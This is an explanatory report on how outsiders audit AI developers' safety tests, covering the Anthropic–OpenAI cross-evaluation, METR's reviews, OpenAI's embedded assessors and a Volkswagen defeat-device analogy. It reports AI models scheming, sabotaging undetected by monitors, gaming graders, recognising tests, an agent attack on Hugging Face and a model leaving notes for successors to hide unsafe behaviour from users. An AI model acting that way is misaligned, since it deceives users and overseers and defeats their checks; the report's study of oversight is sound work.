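In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models to keep them from interfering with the tests, and each also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both companies mainly studied how models tend to behave in difficult situations, such as whether they deceive people or help with crimes.

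Anthropic's main tool was a version of Claude that acted as an auditor, inventing scenarios and holding long conversations with the model under test. Claude Opus 4 then scored about 1,250 conversations, usually without seeing the model's name. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. The o3 model refused harmless requests most often, but in only about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic also used another automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack, to investigate each model 50 times. In those tests, o3 was no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse, so its ranking depended on the test.

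OpenAI used tests that it had built for its own models. In one, a model has to keep a password secret from the user, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. In another, the models had to answer factual questions without searching the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more false statements. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people or breaks its commitments to reach a goal. It used 13 simulated situations developed with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. It ran each situation 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

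Both companies warned against precise comparisons, partly because neither company's tests suited the other's models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and in most tests it made OpenAI's models use tools through plain text instead of the usual interface. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, and Bowman and colleagues say the software was almost certainly the cause. The software also discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, a handicap that OpenAI later criticised in ARC Prize's test software. In a test of whether models could carry out harmful tasks without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often, but Anthropic attributes most of the difference to its software.

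OpenAI's tests may have made Claude look better than it is. OpenAI developed most of the scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. For another test, it found prompts by attacking particular models and then reused them word for word. Claude may have resisted some of these attacks only because they were designed for other models.

OpenAI also found faults in its scoring. For one test, it took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and used an automated grader to judge the answers. The grader rated the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Staff who read the answers found that the grader had often penalised models for steering a request towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly. They concluded that most of the apparent difference came from the grader's mistakes, which a re-run would probably have repeated.

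In the exchange, each company designed some of the tests run on its rival's models, but neither verified the other's earlier results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 with its own tasks, settings and scoring, so a different result would not have shown that Anthropic had made a mistake. OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as "external validation" of its view that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are relatively safe. Agreement between different tests makes that view more credible, but OpenAI found no consistent difference between reasoning models and others in its own scheming tests.

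Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise with unfamiliar models. It thinks publishing test materials would let more outsiders use them, and it has released some of its own. Published materials also make re-runs easier, but other developers may train their models on them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

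A test result supports a safety claim only as part of an argument, and an outsider can review the whole argument, as METR did for Anthropic in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on harmful goals of its own, for example by corrupting safety research, and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered this risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

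Anthropic gave METR far more information than it made public: the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own staff, sample data from earlier tests, and internal evidence that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, asked further questions, and interviewed employees. It compared the public report with the full text and judged the redactions justified.

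Some of METR's conclusions still depended on Anthropic's answers to questions about how the company had trained the model, how it had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to its checklist. It does not list a rerun of any Anthropic test among its evidence. Its one independent source was its own earlier measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete, which helped it assess the claim about complex tasks.

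METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it assessed and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It thought Opus 4 might be able to act on a simple harmful aim without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If so, the lack of suspicious reasoning in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than the company supposed. METR still thought this unlikely, given Opus 4's limited capabilities and METR's experience with earlier models, and agreed that the overall risk was low.

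Anthropic and METR also disagreed about elicitation. Anthropic said that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought a very expensive set-up, such as one that generated 1,000 answers and took a vote, might make the model reliable on hour-long software tasks. A re-run with changed settings could have tested this. METR treated the disagreement as minor because such a set-up would be impractical and sabotage would probably require much greater abilities.

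Anthropic revised its report during the review. METR's published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted report and other materials, and METR assessed the evidence and reasoning, so this was a methodology review rather than a re-run. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it was not available before release, when a reviewer would have had to rely more heavily on the weak claims or insist on the missing experiments.

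In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed one section of a broader Anthropic risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and it gave METR additional unpublished material. METR questioned the survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Re-running the tests would not have exposed this flaw in the argument. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

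For each of its 2026 reviews, METR published one version based on Anthropic's report as METR first received it and another that accounted for later changes, with an appendix explaining how the two differed. This let readers see how METR's assessment changed as Anthropic revised its report. OpenAI's confidentiality rules had prevented METR from making a similar comparison for gpt-oss.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR carried out this assessment itself instead of responding to a developer's written argument, but it still depended on the four companies' willingness to take part.

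### What the companies had promised

The developers' written policies did not give outsiders a firm right to repeat their tests either. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy 50 per cent for third-party replication, meaning that it has a structured approach but leaves important gaps. They gave OpenAI's 25 per cent, meaning that it partly addresses the subject but gives few details. None of the other ten companies, which included Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, scored above OpenAI.

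The policies also scored low overall, with Anthropic at 34 per cent, OpenAI at 33 and the median at 18. Even a high score would have offered limited reassurance, because a company could promise outside audits and then choose auditors who lacked expertise or independence. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy. The company released a new version in February 2026, after the scoring had closed.

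These scores were a poor predictor of what outsiders could do in the cases above. OpenAI scored lower than Anthropic for replication, but it let reviewers influence the gpt-oss tests before the final runs. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of evidence for the October 2025 review, but METR does not list any repeated tests.

### When repetition costs too much

OpenAI's cost objection applies more to fine-tuning the gpt-oss models than to testing them. Fine-tuning required OpenAI's training software and a great deal of computing. Testing the finished models should have cost much less. ProtocolQA has 108 questions. The cybersecurity tests were larger, with 16 attempts at each of more than 100 puzzles, but outsiders could have repeated them without training a model.

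Outside reviewers would have needed access to the fine-tuned models to re-run OpenAI's biology tests. SecureBio was able to test one of these models, a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. On SecureBio's own tasks, it generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which had no such fine-tuning, but worse than o3. OpenAI could have used a similar arrangement to let an outsider re-run its tests.

The Frontier Model Forum suggested repeating only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and the ProtocolQA results would have qualified. OpenAI reported that every model it tested scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. On a single run of 108 questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 42 per cent would have a standard error of up to √(0.42 × 0.58 / 108), or about 4.7 percentage points, so the model could easily score 38 per cent by chance. A few repeat runs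 would have shown how much the score varied, at a small fraction of the cost of the fine-tuning.

An auditor can identify the critical results only if the developer explains what its conclusion depends on. In October 2025, METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much weight it gave to different pieces of evidence. METR wanted the company to say which findings would change the conclusion if they were wrong. An auditor could also use a list of those findings to decide which tests to repeat first.

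The Forum's approach could still miss mistakes that make a dangerous model look safe. When Epoch tested Grok 4, it counted some connection failures as wrong answers. If a similar fault in a safety test produced a result that was neither surprising nor close to the threshold, nobody would have a reason to repeat it. Auditors could reduce this problem by also repeating a few results chosen at random.

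The money and time needed to re-run tests vary too much to justify refusing all re-runs. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra were expensive, but Anthropic's more independent auditor took about half an hour per investigation, so all 50 investigations of a model would take about 25 hours if run one after another. OpenAI found Anthropic's models straightforward to test, although it thought more standardized test software would make future exchanges easier.

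The cost objection is strongest for the fine-tuning. If OpenAI had trained the models badly, a re-run of the final tests would have reproduced the low scores. Outsiders would have had to redo the training to find out whether a better attacker could get higher scores from the model. Anyone with enough computing power could try this after OpenAI published gpt-oss, but by then the result could not affect the decision to release it.

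A developer can instead use its own computers to run training that an outsider specifies. OpenAI did some of this when it added a kind of training data that METR had recommended. But OpenAI could reject any recommendation, and its 14-day limit excluded longer experiments. Cost is a good reason for OpenAI to run the experiments itself, but a much weaker one for letting it make the final decision about which ones to run.

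## OpenAI's embedded assessors in 2026

The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests worked mainly from documents, and OpenAI decided which of their suggestions to follow. An embedded assessor works inside the developer and could in principle repeat a test with other settings or examine a model months before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded assessors roughly the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI announced two months later allow much less access than that, but more than most earlier outside testing did.

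### From the pledges to the agreements

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to control the pace of development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, which he called "employee-like access".

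Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) counts four areas that assessors could examine and seven principles, one of which gives the developer time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas as safety cases (a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use), critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misbehaviour by models. Several assessments could run in parallel for weeks or months, during training and after release.

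OpenAI also wanted both sides to define and agree on each request, and wanted access to be proportionate and within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. These principles were already narrower than Altman's promise, because employees also work within limits but do not usually have to negotiate each question before they can look at the evidence.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives an assessor no right of entry that a court could enforce.

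OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research lab that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but not the pledge, but he still welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to sign. ITPro puts more emphasis on political pressure, and notes that California sued OpenAI in the same week.

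### Why testing the final checkpoint comes too late

Outside evaluators have often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and some of the worst dangers could arise then. A model that works against its developer might start running inside the company without permission, or try to corrupt its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

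Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes another case. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself. An outsider who tested only the finished model might well have missed it.

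A right to repeat finished tests on the final checkpoint would therefore leave out much of what Apollo wants to examine. An auditor could repeat all of those tests perfectly and learn nothing about what the model did inside the company three months earlier. Extending the right to earlier checkpoints would help, provided the developer keeps them and the harness it used at the time. But some of the evidence does not come from tests. Nobody can replay several months of internal use, and repeating a large training run would be extremely expensive, so an auditor also needs a right to inspect the records of both.

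Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Re-running the final tests is still useful despite Apollo's argument, because customers receive the final checkpoint and the developer relies on its scores when deciding whether to release it. If a faulty harness makes that model look safe, an assessor who spends four months reading training records may never notice the fault.

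### Four agreements with different terms

OpenAI gave each assessor a different job. The table combines OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with details from ITPro and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Control over the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Apollo tests four agreed claims |
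| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI's existing tests define the subject |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

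On paper, METR has the most freedom over its methods. It will mainly study one run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can design its own searches and elicitation experiments, but only within that run and within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements".

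In an October proposal, METR said that outside experimenters should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, found by Mother Jones, that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The arrangement sounds provisional. In the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it "intend[s]" to conduct two assessments with METR, and it has only "preliminarily agreed" to the other one, which concerns its monitoring system.

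Goodfire's work is the hardest to count as an outside check. Its researchers will use their company's software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models, find faults during training and help correct them. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and the Frontier Model Forum would call it supplementation. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire helps correct a model during training, someone else should judge whether the correction worked.

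### What Transluce may do with OpenAI's tests

Transluce's assignment is the closest of the four to checking a developer's tests. Transluce will examine OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and alignment evaluations test whether the model does what its developer intends. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in these evaluations and ways to improve them.

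As ITPro describes it, this is a methodology review. ITPro does not say that Transluce may run the evaluations itself or change them. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only models that OpenAI has approved, so any re-runs the agreement might allow would be limited to those models.

Suppose OpenAI runs a model through 1,000 simulated conversations and finds that it deceives the user in one. Transluce reads the scenarios and notices that hardly any give the model a reason to lie. If Transluce may only re-run the evaluation, it will probably get a similarly low rate and confirm the result of a test that is too easy. If it may change the scenarios, it can add a reason to lie and measure how much the rate of deception changes.

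If Transluce may only review the evaluation, it can identify the weakness and recommend better scenarios, but it has to rely on OpenAI to run them. METR was in that position with gpt-oss. Permission to run the evaluations with its own changes would therefore be the most useful to Transluce. It would already have the documents that explain how they work, so it would need little more than computing power and suitable access to the models.

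### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms, which is one form of scheming.

On 1 October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

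1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

OpenAI adopted these claims almost unchanged, so an outside organisation wrote the questions for this assessment, whereas OpenAI had decided which subjects reviewers could raise for gpt-oss. Read literally, though, the small changes in wording leave OpenAI with less to prove. OpenAI's version says that evaluations "do not elicit subversion", whereas Apollo had originally asked about the model's propensity, and a model may be inclined to do something that a particular test fails to provoke. OpenAI also says that subversive reasoning would be "detectable", whereas Apollo's October list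 says "detected", and detectable reasoning goes unnoticed if nobody is monitoring. Apollo's own November announcement uses the softer wording too, so this may only be loose drafting.

Only the claim about evaluations can be checked mainly by re-running tests. To check the claim about incentives, Apollo has to study the training itself. UA.News reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo could look for tasks that rewarded a model for evading a control, then compare checkpoints from before and after that training. It has reason to look there because, in its earlier work with OpenAI, models could increasingly favour what the automated grader would reward over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning progressed.

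The claim that a model *never* attempted subversion is much harder to verify. Suppose Apollo reads a random sample of 10,000 records of internal use, out of 10 million, and finds no attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or some 3,000 attempts in the whole collection. OpenAI will also give Apollo the behaviour that its monitoring systems have flagged, which makes the search easier but will not include any attempts the monitors missed.

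Confidence in the claim about internal use therefore depends on how well the monitors work. Apollo could test them by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch. Another assessor could then repeat the test.

Assessors also have limited time to read so much material. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". Apollo's six people will have far longer, but they will probably also have to rely on AI for some of the reading.

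OpenAI can restrict what the assessors see. The agreement covers only the four claims, particular models and particular periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because the information is unfavourable. An outsider may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld something, because a document that reveals a weakness in its monitoring could be both unfavourable and a security risk.

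### Who decides what an assessor may publish

Before the pledges, OpenAI had considerable control over publication. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, another version that METR calls "railfree", and access to the model's private reasoning.

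METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot that ended on 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and gave them devices that had to stay in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. It had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose the redactions.

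The assessors had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified the fixes. A rule that gives developers time to make repairs before publication is sensible when a report could help an attacker, but it leaves readers with only the developer's word that the repairs worked. The assessor should be able to repeat its test afterwards.

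In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. One proposal would have had company employees observe the evaluators at work, and another would have banned evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for one team to compare several developers by the same method.

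OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But the details of a training method, for example, could be both a trade secret and essential evidence for judging whether the method taught a model to deceive.

Apollo's terms deal with this better than those of the summer pilot. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, it will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It calls its right to describe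 the limits of its own work "meta-transparency".

Stricter rules apply to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as computer logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo had no other evidence, Apollo would leave the engineer's statement out of the report, but could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited the conclusions.

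The rule is partly reasonable, because an employee can be wrong and an assessor should look for confirmation. But it also gives OpenAI a veto over facts for which an employee's word is the only evidence. When a report is redacted, readers have to trust Apollo's judgement instead of checking it. That is better than trusting the developer alone, and Apollo can at least tell readers where the gaps are, because it has the right to discuss them.

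Anthropic had announced fewer details by October. It said its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, but it was still working out Faculty's access and reporting terms. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. That would give them more control over test design than any of OpenAI's four agreements clearly provides. But Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. If Faculty counts as new, its reports will not meet Amodei's standard of publication "without editorial control".

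### The dispute over "employee-like access"

The strongest criticism of OpenAI's agreements concerns conversations with its staff. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wanted to report a problem privately would therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

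Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could help assessors check tests. If a team ran an evaluation five times and reported only the best result, its messages might mention the other four runs. An assessor with only the official test records might never know to ask for them.

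Mother Jones objects more broadly that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers and can set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but most of its evidence comes from the published terms, so readers can judge the objection for themselves. Different terms can be justified, since METR needs training transcripts for its work, while Transluce needs the details of OpenAI's evaluations. The more serious problem is that OpenAI can decide which people and models each assessor sees.

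Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". In his view, Altman's phrase was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

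Korbak's opinion deserves weight because he had seen from the inside what outside investigators need. He may also have a grievance against the company that dismissed him. The NPR story does not give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three or establish that it did so because of their views on outside assessment. The published terms are better evidence that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise.

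OpenAI defends the programme as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

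The lack of standards is a fair explanation for a cautious pilot, especially since OpenAI has to protect trade secrets. It does not explain why OpenAI must approve each conversation, since OpenAI could bind assessors to secrecy and still let them choose whom to interview. OpenAI also cannot blame missing standards for the gap between the agreements and the pledge, because Altman himself chose "employee-like access" as the standard.

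## Volkswagen's emissions tests and AI models that recognise a test

American car regulators can demand a manufacturer's vehicles and repeat its official tests without its agreement, a right that OpenAI's embedded assessors lack. Regulators did not catch Volkswagen this way. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test lasted. A small university study exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads. AI models now sometimes recognise tests too, so an auditor who faithfully repeats a developer's test may get the same misleading result as the developer.

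### Who ran the American tests

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on exhaust pollution and prescribes the tests. In the main test, the FTP-75, a car drives on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Two other tests simulate aggressive driving and hot weather with the air conditioning on. The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The limit for the cars involved was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

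Manufacturers ran these tests themselves and submitted the results, according to a news report on the website of Rep. DeGette's office. The EPA could then repeat the tests, which it calls confirmatory testing. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, describes two more checks on cars after production. Manufacturers had to test a sample of cars, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory, choosing some at random and others based on complaints and earlier data. Neither check indicated a problem with the Volkswagens.

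The EPA also had the power to change the test. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to manufacturers, Bunker (2015) cited existing regulations that let the agency test cars for defeat devices under any driving conditions it could reasonably expect in normal use. Defeat devices are parts or programs that disable a car's pollution controls. But Bunker wrote the letter a week after the scandal broke. Until then, critics had called the EPA's procedures predictable and outdated, Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press.

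### Three diesel cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how diesel cars performed outside the laboratory. European researchers had found that diesels emitted on average four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on certain road routes. The ICCT hired West Virginia University to test cars sold under the stricter American limits. The university's team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

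*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The team chose three diesel vehicles from the 2012 and 2013 model years, checked their computers for fault codes, and fitted each with a portable system that analysed the exhaust during driving. It then drove them on five Californian routes: a highway, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. It also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between California and Washington State.

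The report called the vehicles A, B and C. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, later confirmed that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens, and Yacobucci identifies the third as a BMW. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), tested both Volkswagens on the official cycle in its own laboratory.

| Vehicle | Nitrogen oxide control | Emissions on the five road routes | Emissions on the official cycle |
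|---|---|---|---|
| A, Volkswagen | Trap that stores nitrogen oxides | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B, Volkswagen | Catalyst supplied with urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit |
| C, BMW | Catalyst supplied with urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Neither the conditions nor the equipment could explain such a large difference. The road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less than the cold engine at the start of the official cycle. The team also checked the accuracy of its portable system against CARB's laboratory instruments. Vehicle B even stayed below the limit on flat stretches of highway at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

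Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three vehicles. They were right to be careful. The BMW emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road, yet Yacobucci wrote in September 2015 that only Volkswagen was accused of using a defeat device. High road emissions justified further investigation, but regulators still had to find out why a car that passed in the laboratory exceeded the limit on the road.

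### How Volkswagen came to admit it

Volkswagen first responded by repeating the outsiders' work. Michael Horn, head of its American business, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the company's engineers in Germany had rechecked the university's results on their own equipment and, as he understood it, confirmed them. Volkswagen told regulators that a software problem was the cause and began a voluntary recall in December 2014.

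According to the EPA's notice of violation, CARB began testing recalled cars in May 2015, in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had done little good. CARB's letter to Volkswagen describes how CARB engineers then altered the laboratory test by running the middle part of the official cycle repeatedly. Nitrogen oxide emissions kept rising, even though the catalyst was hot enough to control them. None of Volkswagen's technical accounts fitted the results, and the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a better explanation. Horn (2015) says in his written testimony that Volkswagen disclosed the defeat device to both agencies on 3 September.

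The notice the EPA issued on 18 September described software that read the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. The notice, as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, says these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". In normal driving, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Grundler and Brooks (2015), two EPA officials, told Congress that about 482,000 cars had the software.

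On 25 September, the EPA and CARB told manufacturers that they would add new tests for defeat devices. By 2 November, CARB (2015) had results that appeared to confirm a defeat device in Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre engines, and the EPA put their emissions at up to nine times the standard. The regulators had found in under six weeks what years of standard testing had missed. But they already had good reason to suspect Volkswagen, so this does not show how quickly the new tests would have caught a company that was not under suspicion.

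EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the eventual total at about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

### Why repeating the test would not have helped

CARB had in effect re-run the test before anyone knew about the software. Its staff were independent of Volkswagen, used their own laboratory and followed the official procedure. Vehicle A's average over two runs met the limit, as did Vehicle B's over three. Vehicle B's average was more than ten standard deviations below the limit. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but even so, Vehicle B was very unlikely to have passed by chance.

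Repeating the test would have made the regulators more confident in the wrong conclusion, because each run gave the software the same signals and it turned on the same emissions controls. Better instruments or more honest technicians would not have prevented this.

The road tests changed the signals because the driver turned the steering wheel and the speed no longer followed the official pattern. CARB's altered laboratory cycle also departed from the pattern, but it kept the car on rollers in controlled conditions. Road testing showed how much the cars polluted in ordinary driving, and the altered cycle ruled out hills, traffic and weather as the explanation for the extra pollution.

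Taking the testing away from manufacturers would not have been enough, because an independent tester can also get a false result if the test is predictable. Yacobucci notes that Europe relied more on government testing before cars went on sale, and that its system did not uncover the cheating either.

### What Europe changed

Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, many of them in Europe. The weakness of Europe's laboratory tests was already well known. ICCT (2014) had combined data from 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, including the West Virginia measurements. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval process. Fortune (2016) reported that Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport and air quality office, later told the European Parliament that experts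 had widely considered the European test cycle inadequate since the 1990s.

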